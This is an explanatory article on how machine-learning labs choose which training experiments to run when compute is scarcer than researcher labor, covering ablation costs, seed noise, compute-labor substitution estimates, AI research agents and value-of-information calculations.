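# Choosing informative experiments when compute is scarcer than researcher labor

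## Research compute, experiments and the decision to be made

Experiment selection in machine learning is the problem of deciding which trial runs a laboratory should use its computing power for. Training a language model involves many choices, and theory settles few of them, so researchers try the options and measure the results. Each trial occupies expensive processors for hours or weeks. Until recently, a person also had to think of each trial and write its code, which kept the number of trials waiting for processors fairly small. AI systems now do much of both, so a laboratory can collect far more proposals than it could ever run.

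### What an experiment is and what it costs

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training adjusts the parameters step by step to improve the predictions. The training recipe is everything the researchers fix beforehand: the architecture, the data, the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the parameters) and settings such as the size of each adjustment. In a typical experiment, they train one model with the current recipe, the baseline, and another with a modified recipe, then compare the two.

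Intuition is a poor substitute for experiments. Training on scientific papers does not reliably produce stronger models and can make small ones worse, even though the papers look like ideal training text. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) gives this example in its account of how Hugging Face, a company that builds and hosts open models, made the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3. The company's standard test was to train a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens with one part of the recipe changed. Practitioners call such a test an ablation. Strictly, an ablation removes or switches a component to learn how much it contributes, but people use the word for almost any controlled change.

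One of these tests ran on eight H100s, a data-center processor made by Nvidia, for about a day and a half. Compute use is usually measured in GPU-hours, one graphics processor working for one hour, so the test used roughly 290. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, which puts the test's cost between about $400 and $900. A job that crashes overnight can cost as much as one that settles a question, because GPU-hours measure only machine time. Denain and Wu also note that experiments tend to use processors less efficiently than final training does, because of waiting, failed jobs and debugging.

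Individual tests take little compute, but they add up. Hugging Face ran more than 100 ablations for SmolLM3, which took 115,200 GPU-hours in total, or roughly 1,000 each. Debugging and a forced restart took another 46,080, and the main training run took 276,480. For every 100 GPU-hours in the main run, the team used about 58 on ablations, debugging and the restart.

### What the scores measure

The basic score is the loss. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token; the loss is the average, over a body of text, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

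$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

A lower loss is better. Perplexity is the loss in another form, $e^{L}$. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a loss of about 2.3 and a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. Researchers compute both on held-out text, which is not in the training data.

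Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should adopt this measure as a common yardstick. OpenAI, where Pachocki is chief scientist, published the argument along with the log-perplexity (in effect, the loss) of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If a year of work at a leading company could lower the loss by only about 0.02, a single good change to a training recipe may well affect only the third decimal place.

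Loss can also mislead. Hugging Face points out that a model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on web pages because encyclopedia prose is easier to predict, which does not show that the model is more capable. Losses also can't be compared between models with different tokenizers, the components that split text into tokens. And an average over all text can hide a gain in mathematics. So researchers also test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Examples include MMLU for academic knowledge across 57 subjects, HellaSwag for common sense about everyday situations, GSM8K for school mathematics, and HumanEval for writing short programs.

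Benchmarks are a coarser measure. HumanEval has 164 problems. AIME'24, a mathematics competition that many papers use to compare reasoning models, has 30, so one more correct answer moves the score by about 3 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine already trained models 20 times each, changing only the randomness in how they generated answers, and found that scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points.

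### Why the same experiment gives different results

Retraining a model with a different seed also changes its final score slightly, even when everything else stays the same. The seed is a number that determines the model's random starting parameters and the random order of its training data. The resulting variation is called seed noise, and researchers usually express it as the standard deviation of the final score over several runs that differ only in their seed.

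*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that five training runs of a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens had final losses with a standard deviation of 0.0082. Varying only the initial weights gave 0.0076, and varying only the data order gave 0.0072, so fixing just one of them reduces the spread only slightly.

If one run has standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between the averages of two recipes with $n$ runs each has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. With one run of each recipe and $\sigma = 0.0082$, that is 0.0116, which is enough to hide a true improvement of 0.01. The team would need six runs of each recipe, twelve in all, for an improvement of that size to be at least two standard deviations above zero.

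Noise varies a great deal with the model and the measure, though, and some effects are much larger than the noise. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested a warm-up phase on artificial bracket sequences in 3-billion-parameter models. Over three seeds, the baseline's benchmark average was 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, and the warm-up added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so one seed would have been enough to see the gain. On a separate test of grammar, the effect of the same warm-up ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 depending on the seed, so a team with a single run could have reported either a gain or a loss. *Physics of Language Models* (2025), by contrast, found that benchmark accuracy varied greatly over eight seeds in 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, even when all of them saw the data in the same order. HellaSwag was among the few measures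 that held fairly steady.

Most teams never find out how noisy their experiments are, because measuring the noise takes several times as much compute as running each experiment once. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) ran every pretraining experiment once because of cost. As a partial check, it trained the last tenth of one run three times, each on a different portion of data, and the average scores differed by only about 0.1 point. But the three runs shared their first nine tenths, so the check misses any differences that arise earlier. *Signal and Noise* (2025) treats repeated training of large models as too expensive and proposes using the fluctuation in score between the last few saved snapshots of a single run as a stand-in.

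The error bar that papers usually print reflects the chance selection of benchmark questions, not the variation between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), that sampling error was 3.4 points either way on 1,000 questions, and the variation between training runs was about twice as large. The paper acknowledges that its earlier comparisons had been "finer than our ruler could resolve".

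### Research compute, final training and serving

Research compute is the computing power used for experiments. The same chips are also needed for the final training run that produces a released model and for answering users' requests, which the industry calls inference or serving.

Experiments take a surprisingly large share of total compute. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power in AI, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that the final training runs for its released models accounted for 9.6 percent of it. The shares were 12.3 percent and 22.6 percent for two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. These figures cover only three companies and have wide error bars. The remaining compute also includes generating synthetic training data and training unreleased models, so it somewhat overstates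 the amount spent on experiments. For SmolLM3, by contrast, the main run took 63 percent of the total. Hugging Face was counting only the pretraining of one model and started with a working recipe from its predecessor, whereas a frontier company pays for all the directions it explores.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and development and serving in 2025. For Anthropic in the same year, Epoch AI uses press reports of $4.1 billion for training and research and about $2.7 billion for serving.

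### When proposals become cheap

A research agent is an AI system that proposes, codes, runs and interprets experiments with little human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an April 2026 project in which agents built on Claude received an open problem, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and a human-written scoring rubric. The agents designed every experiment themselves, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. They did much better on the rubric than two human researchers had in a week, but the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

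Ordinary coding has moved the same way. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling about every month. Anthropic concludes that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still requires compute, and that the question is now which experiments are worth running.

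*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides AI research and development into implementation (writing code, debugging, running experiments) and research taste, which is skill at picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. Experimental taste is the part of research taste that is still needed once the problem has been chosen. It is skill at deciding what to try next and what to conclude from the outcome.

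Jaffe and Sherburn also found a way to measure research judgment. In their benchmark, a person or a model designs the experiments, a separate AI system writes all the code, and each attempt has 40 GPU-hours on a single H100. The score is a compute multiplier, which is the compute an expert needs to reach a given result divided by the compute the person or model being tested needs. If the expert takes 20 GPU-hours and the model takes 10, the multiplier is 2. By this definition, better judgment and more hardware are only partly interchangeable, because the experiments run one after another and a second machine would not give the same chance to learn from each result before planning the next.

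### Ten thousand GPU-hours and 64 proposals

In an invented example, a team has 10,000 GPU-hours to improve its training recipe, and its research agents have proposed 64 changes. A full-size run, which is a test at the largest scale the research budget allows, takes 1,000 GPU-hours, so the budget covers at most ten. The smallest useful proxy run, a smaller run used to predict the full-size result, takes 20. After the research, the company will train the real model in a production run of 100,000 GPU-hours, which has a separate budget.

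| What the team might run | GPU-hours | Share of the research budget |
|---|---|---|
| One smallest proxy run | 20 | 0.2% |
| One full-size run | 1,000 | 10% |
| One smallest proxy run for each proposal | 1,280 | 12.8% |
| One full-size run for each proposal | 64,000 | 640% |
| The production run (separate budget) | 100,000 | 1,000% |

Testing every proposal at full size would take 6.4 times the budget. The budget covers only ten full-size runs, one of which has to be the baseline. The team could test nine proposals once each, with no repeats to measure seed noise, and the other 55 would go untested.

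The opposite plan is to test every proposal with one small run. This uses 1,280 GPU-hours and leaves 8,720, enough for eight full-size runs with some left over. But small runs can mispredict large ones, and 64 noisy comparisons will produce false winners. Even if none of the changes had any effect, the best result of the 64 would look better than a well-measured baseline by about 2.3 times the seed noise. The proposals may also interact. Each can be in the recipe or out of it, which makes $2^{64}$ possible recipes, about 18 billion billion.

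Mistakes at this stage matter because the production run that follows will use ten times the team's whole research budget. A change that lets the production run reach the same quality with 5 percent less compute saves 5,000 GPU-hours, half of that budget. A harmful change that goes undetected wastes compute on the same scale. The team also has less compute for research, relative to its production run, than Hugging Face had for SmolLM3, where the ablations alone used about 42 percent as much compute as the main run.

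The team's decisions come roughly in this order:

1. Whether compute is really what holds it back. If its people cannot keep up with the results they already have, choosing better runs will not help much.
2. How much each proposed experiment is worth before anyone has run it, given what the team would do differently depending on the result.
3. How small a test can be and still say something reliable about the full-size model.
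4. How to spread the budget over successive rounds, and when to stop a candidate that is doing badly.
5. Which changes to test together and which to test alone.
6. How to divide the machine when several people or agents want it at once.
7. Which of these choices to hand to an AI system, and which to keep.

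## How to tell whether compute or labor is the limit

The manager of the hypothetical team first needs to know what is limiting the work. The usual argument for blaming compute is that agents have made it easy to propose an experiment and write its code, but the supply of processors has not grown to match, and thinking can't replace running the experiment. On this view, ideas accumulate faster than the team can test them, so what the team learns depends on which ones it runs.

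Each step is open to doubt. Agents may need so much supervision that labor stays expensive. A company may buy more processors as its agents improve. Extra labor may go into reducing the compute each experiment needs, so the same hardware can run more of them. The conclusion also assumes that someone can tell good proposals from bad ones before running them, since otherwise the team would do no better than choosing at random.

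However, if better agents wrote ten times as many proposals, screening each with just one proxy run of the smallest size would take 12,800 GPU-hours, more than the whole research budget.

### Trading labor against compute

Economists use a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields, to describe how far one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a standard one to AI research:

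$$F(K,L) = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $K$ is research compute, $L$ is cognitive labor (the work of researchers, or of AI systems that can do the same job), and $F$ is the effective research effort they produce together. The weight $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how readily labor can replace compute. When $\sigma = 1$, the formula reduces to the Cobb-Douglas form, $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$.

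With an elasticity above one, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. Below one, they are complements, and even unlimited labor can raise research effort only to a ceiling of $\gamma^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}K$. At zero, the team needs them in fixed proportions, like drivers and trucks. The table shows research effort as labor grows and compute stays fixed, with both inputs weighted equally and effort starting at 1.

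| Elasticity | Labor × 10 | Labor × 100 | Ceiling with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | none |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A tenfold increase in labor multiplies progress by 3.2 if the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor is 1, and by 2.4 if it is 0.7. Few laboratories could measure their own progress closely enough to tell the two apart. With a hundredfold increase, the difference is obvious.

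Choosing experiments carefully still matters when the elasticity is high. In this formula, an extra GPU-hour adds effort in proportion to $(F/K)^{1/\sigma}$. When labor rises tenfold, that contribution grows by a factor of about 3.2 if the elasticity is 1, and about 3.5 if it is 0.7. Even at 2.58, where labor replaces compute easily, it grows by a factor of 1.8. More labor makes each GPU-hour more valuable in all three cases, so wasting one loses more research effort.

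### What four companies bought

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from the way companies responded to prices. If a company keeps its costs as low as it can, the formula implies

$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

where $w$ is the wage and $r$ the price of compute. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily swap one for the other buys much more compute per researcher. A company that needs fixed proportions keeps its mix. Whitfill and Wu fitted this equation to 27 firm-years (each a single company in a single year) from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

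Then they changed one assumption. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, keep getting larger, and experiments may have to grow with them to remain informative. So they replaced compute in the formula with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

$$E = x\,\frac{K_{\text{research}}}{K_{\text{training}}}$$

The fraction is the number of full-scale frontier training runs that the research compute could support, and $x$ is an allowance for learning from smaller runs. With this version, the estimated elasticity dropped to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model does not permit a negative elasticity, so the result is treated as zero, which would mean that more labor adds nothing without more experiments.

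The two versions lead to opposite conclusions about the same history because they use different prices. One uses the price of a unit of compute, which fell sharply relative to wages. The other uses the price of an experiment at a given fraction of frontier size, which rose faster than wages. Labor's share of spending fell in both. A company that spends a growing share on something that is getting cheaper is probably substituting it for labor. If that thing is getting more expensive, the company probably can't do without it.

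Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by construction, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. Training compute also ends up on both sides of the second equation, which helps explain why it fits the data almost perfectly. The ratio itself looks doubtful, because Wu later estimated with Denain that OpenAI's other research and development compute in 2024 was more than nine times what its final training runs used. If the ratio is wrong by the same factor every year, the estimates are unaffected, but if that factor changed over time, both could be off.

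The headcounts also include product and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. Restricting the sample to 2020 and later lowers the first estimate to 1.49. A different calculation of compute prices lowers it below one, to 0.89, although Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar. The second estimate stayed at or below zero in the same checks. Whitfill and Wu also assume that AI contributed no research labor in these years, so the data contain nothing like a sudden tenfold increase in labor with compute held fixed.

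*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026), a study of how far AI can speed up its own development, calls these findings inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu co-wrote it.

### How labor could stretch a fixed machine

Extra labor has its best chance of helping by raising the factor $x$. If results at a thousandth of frontier size predict frontier results accurately, $x$ is 1,000, and the compute for one frontier training run is enough for 1,000 experiments. The invented team's research budget is a tenth of the compute for its production run. A full-size test uses a hundredth of the production run's compute, so at that scale $x$ is 100 and the budget covers ten experiments. The smallest proxy runs use a five-thousandth, so the budget covers 500 of them, but they are useful only if they predict something about the production model.

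Whitfill and Wu point out that a constant $x$ does not affect their estimate of the elasticity. A rising $x$ would affect it. If agents could learn the same thing from runs half the size, the team could run twice as many experiments on the same processors.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a Forethought research note, Tom Davidson reports that economists' estimates for other industries imply that unlimited labor on fixed compute would speed up AI software progress by a factor of 2 to 100. One estimate for American manufacturing, an elasticity of 0.7, implies a factor of about 5 or 6. Davidson considers anything below 10 implausible, because an unlimited supply of excellent researchers could design better experiments, run them on smaller models, stop failures early and optimize all the software. Factories have no obvious equivalent of running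 an experiment on a smaller model. The manufacturing estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by only about a factor of two, and they measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI labor may also become smarter and faster.

Davidson also disputes that experiments have to be near the frontier. For a decade, training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute an experiment needs at a given level of capability. Whitfill and Wu's formula excludes this effect because they assume that better algorithms increase the effective compute of the frontier run and the research budget by the same proportion. The disagreement is about when a small model's results are informative. Better algorithms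 reduce the compute needed for testing if the model only has to reach a certain ability, but not if it has to be a certain fraction of the final model's size.

Davidson settles on an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1, which implies a ceiling of 32 times today's pace or higher. On that view, compute becomes a serious obstacle only after labor has grown by several orders of magnitude. Davidson describes the note as rough and bases its ceilings on judgment and conversations with researchers, so it shows that a high elasticity is plausible but doesn't measure one. Teams still have reason to use compute carefully, since nearly all the uses Davidson lists for abundant labor are ways of choosing, shrinking or stopping experiments.

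Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the time that machine-learning experiments take to run as the main constraint on faster progress. Running time is a slightly different limit from the amount of compute. With twice as many processors, a team can run twice as many experiments at once, but five week-long experiments still take five weeks if each depends on the result of the one before. Adding more agents doesn't reduce that time unless they find a way to shorten the runs.

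### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

Labor has become more plentiful at the leading companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that before June, coding agents in the company's research organization ran for fewer total hours than the humans worked, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Those hours are not equivalent to a skilled researcher's, since more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning.

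*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports similarly uneven results from the company's November figures. Agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own and succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference. If a team's experiments need difficult changes to its serving software, skilled engineering could easily still be the limit.

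The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. Either the use of agents or the large growth in the company's compute since 2025 could have produced the record, so it isn't good evidence that agents lead to more experiments. OpenAI says compute may become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks shrink.

Agents also use compute themselves, which may leave less for the experiments they propose. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 a day of agent time in August, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. By November, according to Udinmwen, the heaviest users used as much as $23,000 a day. At $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, $600 would buy 200 to 400 GPU-hours, about what one of Hugging Face's standard ablations uses, and $23,000 would buy 7,700 to 15,300, roughly the invented team's entire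 research budget. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices, but Cunningham and colleagues cite the company's statement that the share of research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

Anthropic offers the best evidence on whether progress can speed up anyway. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. It found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounts for roughly 80 percent of the current acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models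 are included.

Outsiders can't check the finding that matters most here, which is the one about bottlenecks. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks.

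Taken at face value, a doubling of the pace of AI progress would still strain compute heavily. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that if better algorithms alone doubled the pace of overall progress, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labor and experiment compute are equally important and the elasticity of substitution between them is one, labor must grow by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra guesses that the present figure is about ten, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The required labor depends heavily on the elasticity. Tripling the pace of algorithmic improvement would take about 26 times the labor at an elasticity of 0.7, and would be impossible with any amount of labor at 0.5.

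So METR's result would count against the lowest elasticities if Anthropic's research compute had stayed fixed, but it probably didn't. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more research compute. In Tadepalli's model, progress is proportional to labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45, and allowing for the extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. This also weakens the original argument's claim that processors fail to keep up, since large companies can buy more of them, although a team with a fixed allocation can't.

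### How a manager can find out

Published estimates of the elasticity range from zero to well above two, so a manager has to check whether compute or labor limits their own team. Ideally, Cunningham and colleagues would have companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute and compare their progress. Since that is expensive, they suggest asking managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The answers below are invented, with current progress set to 1.

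| Twice the researchers | Twice the compute | Twice both | Likely limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | Compute |
| 1.8 | 1.1 | 2.0 | Labor |
| 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.0 | Neither; add whichever is cheaper |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.0 | Each holds back the other; add both |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | Something else, such as data, running time or slow decisions |

Several people should answer separately, because a manager who has just lost an argument over processors will probably say compute is the limit. "Researchers" should include their agents, or the answers will describe how the team used to work. The question is better at finding today's limit than at measuring the elasticity. With equal weights, doubling one input multiplies output by 1.47 at an elasticity of 2.58 and by 1.41 at an elasticity of 1, and nobody can guess precisely enough to tell these apart. Asking about ten times the labor separates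 the cases better, but almost no one has experience of it.

A team can check whether compute or labor is the limit, without relying on opinion, by recording two waits: how long a tested experiment waits for a processor, and how long a finished result waits for someone to act on it. If experiments wait a long time and results are acted on quickly, the limit is probably compute. If results sit unread for a week, labor is the likelier limit, and more runs will only add to the backlog. The number of proposals in the queue is a poor measure because agents can add more with almost no effort. A better test is how much the team would lose without the least promising run now on the machine. If it would lose little, compute is not yet scarce, however long the queue is.

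The simplest sign is idle processors. If GPUs sit idle while approved experiments wait, the limit is engineering, scheduling or people. OpenAI showed the opposite pattern in August 2026, when new security rules restricted work on its Astra model. The processors allocated to Astra-class training and experiments fell by 59.2 percent in the following week, but other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had other work ready to run, though we can't tell from this how valuable it was. A few weeks earlier, a security shutdown had caused reinforcement-learning compute to fall sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows, and the limit during that time was working infrastructure.

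A machine can also be busy when labor is the limit, because crashed jobs and repeated debugging runs keep processors occupied. For SmolLM3, debugging and the restart used 40 percent as many GPU-hours as the ablations. A team with a busy machine and a high failure rate may gain more from adding a good engineer than from adding GPUs.

Compute appears to be the limit for the invented team. Screening 64 proposals with the smallest runs leaves enough compute for eight full-size runs, and doubling the team's compute would raise that to 18. Doubling the number of proposals instead would lower it to seven. If the proposals' true effects follow a bell curve around zero, the best of 128 would be only about a tenth better than the best of 64, even if the team could identify it. More proposals of the same quality would therefore help this team very little, and better proposals would help more.

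The manager should still ask why the budget is 10,000 GPU-hours. At the prices above, that much compute costs $15,000 to $30,000, a tenth of the cost of the production run. If the limit is a budget decision that someone could change, raising it may be cheaper than working around it.

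## Estimating what an experiment is worth before running it

The invented team is short of compute, so it has to rank its 64 proposals before it has results for any of them. Decision analysts rank possible tests by how much seeing the result first would improve a particular decision, on average. If no possible result would change the decision, the test has no value for that decision, even if the result would be interesting.

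In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Raiffa and Schlaifer worked out the mathematics for business decisions, such as whether to accept a batch of factory parts or inspect it first. In 1966 the decision analyst Ronald Howard added a clairvoyant who can reveal one unknown number, such as the lowest rival bid for a building contract. The builder should pay the clairvoyant at most the amount by which knowing the number raises expected profit, which is called the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). The equivalent figure for real experiments, which have errors, is the expected value of sample information (EVSI).

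If $a$ is the action chosen, $\theta$ the unknown quantity, $y$ the result of the experiment and $U$ the payoff, then

$$\text{EVPI} = E\big[\max_a U(a,\theta)\big] - \max_a E\big[U(a,\theta)\big]$$

$$\text{EVSI} = E_y\big[\max_a E[U(a,\theta)\mid y]\big] - \max_a E\big[U(a,\theta)\big]$$

In both lines, the first term is the expected payoff of choosing after seeing the result, and the second is the expected payoff of choosing now. The difference can't be negative, because the team can always ignore the result. The lecture notes *Sequential Decisions* give the matching theorem: if a free experiment might change the decision, waiting for its result is strictly better than deciding at once. Runs on a shared machine are not free, so the team has to subtract the value of the compute they use.

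### One proposal, step by step

Suppose one proposal is a change to the optimizer, and the decision is whether to include it in the recipe for the 100,000 GPU-hour production run. The value of including it is the compute it saves in that run, which is negative if the change does harm. Leaving it out saves nothing.

An experiment's gains and losses must be measured in the same unit. Raiffa and Schlaifer show that this need not be money, using the example of a clinic whose old drug cures half its patients. A new drug has cured 22 of 49. Trying it on 50 more would probably lose two or three cures, because it looks slightly worse so far, but it might turn out to be better for everyone treated later. Raiffa and Schlaifer calculate a gain of 0.0206 cures per later patient, but their last step swaps two coefficients, and the correct order gives about 0.004. The trial is therefore worthwhile only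 if the decision affects at least roughly 600 later patients, rather than the 110 or so that the printed figure implies. Similarly, for the invented team, doubling the size of the production run would double the value of the same information.

Next, the team writes down its prior, which is what it believes before the test. Most changes to a well-tuned recipe hurt, so the team uses a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean saving of −1,000 GPU-hours and a standard deviation of 2,000. Based on this prior alone, the team would leave the change out. But the change has a 31 percent chance of helping, and if it does, the average saving is about 1,280 GPU-hours.

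A clairvoyant would therefore make no difference 69 percent of the time. The other 31 percent of the time, the team would adopt a change it had been about to reject and save 1,280 GPU-hours on average. Multiplying the two gives about 396. For a prior with negative mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the general formula comes from averaging the saving over the cases where it is positive:

$$\text{EVPI} = \int_{u}^{\infty}(m+sz)\,\varphi(z)\,dz = s\,L(u), \qquad L(u)=\varphi(u)-u\,[1-\Phi(u)], \qquad u=\frac{|m|}{s}$$

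Here $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, and $\Phi$ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. With $u = 0.5$, $L(u)$ is 0.198, and 2,000 times that is 396. The answer is the same if the mean is +1,000. The team would then adopt the change by default, and the clairvoyant's value would come from warning the team when the change is harmful.

A full-size run takes 1,000 GPU-hours. Even if it revealed the saving exactly, the result would be worth only about 400 GPU-hours to this decision, so the team would lose about 600 by running it for this decision alone. Raiffa and Schlaifer recommend working out this upper bound first, because it is much easier to calculate than the value of a real test and is often enough to decide whether to run one.

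The smallest proxy run uses only 20 GPU-hours, but its error has a standard deviation of 2,000. The prior has the same standard deviation, so Bayes' rule gives the two equal weight, and the revised estimate is halfway between the prior mean and the proxy's reading.

| Saving the proxy indicates | Revised estimate | Decision | Gain over leaving it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3,000 | −2,000 | Leave out | 0 |
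| −1,000 | −1,000 | Leave out | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | Either | 0 |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | Adopt | 1,000 |
| 5,000 | 2,000 | Adopt | 2,000 |

The decision changes only if the reading is above 1,000, which has a 24 percent chance. The average revised estimate in those cases is about 830, so the proxy is worth about 200 GPU-hours, ten times the compute it uses.

The formula has the same form as before. Before the run, the team doesn't know what its revised estimate will be, but it does know how the estimate is likely to vary. Raiffa and Schlaifer call this the "preposterous distribution". Its mean is the prior mean $m$, and if the test error has standard deviation $t$, its standard deviation is

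$$r=\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+t^2}}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \text{EVSI}=r\,L\!\left(\frac{|m|}{r}\right)$$

The value of $r$ ranges from 0 for a useless test, which never moves the estimate, to $s$ for a perfect one, which gives the EVPI again. In this case $r$ is 1,414, $|m|/r$ is 0.707 and $L$ is 0.141, which again gives 200.

The proxy is worth that much only if the team uses the result well. If the team adopted every change with a positive reading, it would be taking a noisy number at face value, and the expected gain would drop to 168. If it waited for statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level, it would need a reading above 3,920, and the gain would drop to 83. A significance threshold is set without regard to how much is lost by adopting a bad change or rejecting a good one. Raiffa and Schlaifer compare statisticians' reverence for such conventional cutoffs to superstition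 about the number 13. Even with the best rule, about three in ten of the changes that pass would make the production run less efficient, which the team accepts because the other changes save more than these waste.

The calculation also treats a GPU-hour of research as equal to a GPU-hour of production. If research hours are scarcer, the team should rank tests by production hours gained per research hour. The proxy yields about 10, and a full-size run of this one change yields at most 0.4. If other uses of the research budget yield 5, the proxy is still worth running.

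### How the answer moves with the prior

All figures in the table are in GPU-hours, and the error of the proxy stays at 2,000.

| Prior mean | Prior standard deviation | Value of perfect information | Value of the 20-hour proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 798 | 564 |
| −1,000 | 2,000 | 396 | 200 |
| −2,000 | 2,000 | 167 | 50 |
| −4,000 | 2,000 | 17 | 1 |
| −1,000 | 1,000 | 83 | 2 |
| −1,000 | 4,000 | 1,145 | 983 |

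A test is most valuable when the team could go either way, and this remains true after the proxy has run. The case for a further test is strongest if the proxy reading was around 1,000, which leaves the decision evenly balanced, not if it was very good. Even then, perfect information would be worth only 564, so no proxy result could justify a full-size run to test this change alone. A full-size run would be justified only if the production run were bigger, more decisions depended on the answer, or the test run covered several changes at once.

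The last two rows are more worrying. Lowering the prior standard deviation from 2,000 to 1,000 reduces the proxy's value from ten times its cost to a tenth of it. At 4,000, even a full-size run might be worth its cost. Few researchers could confidently say which of the three values describes their uncertainty about an optimizer setting.

### When the aim is to learn

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed a different measure for experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. The expected information gain is the average reduction in uncertainty about the unknown:

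$$\text{EIG}=H(\theta)-E_y\big[H(\theta\mid y)\big]$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is low when a few values hold nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread widely. Its unit can be the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. With a normal prior and normal error, the gain is

$$\text{EIG}=\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{s^2}{t^2}\right)\ \text{bits}$$

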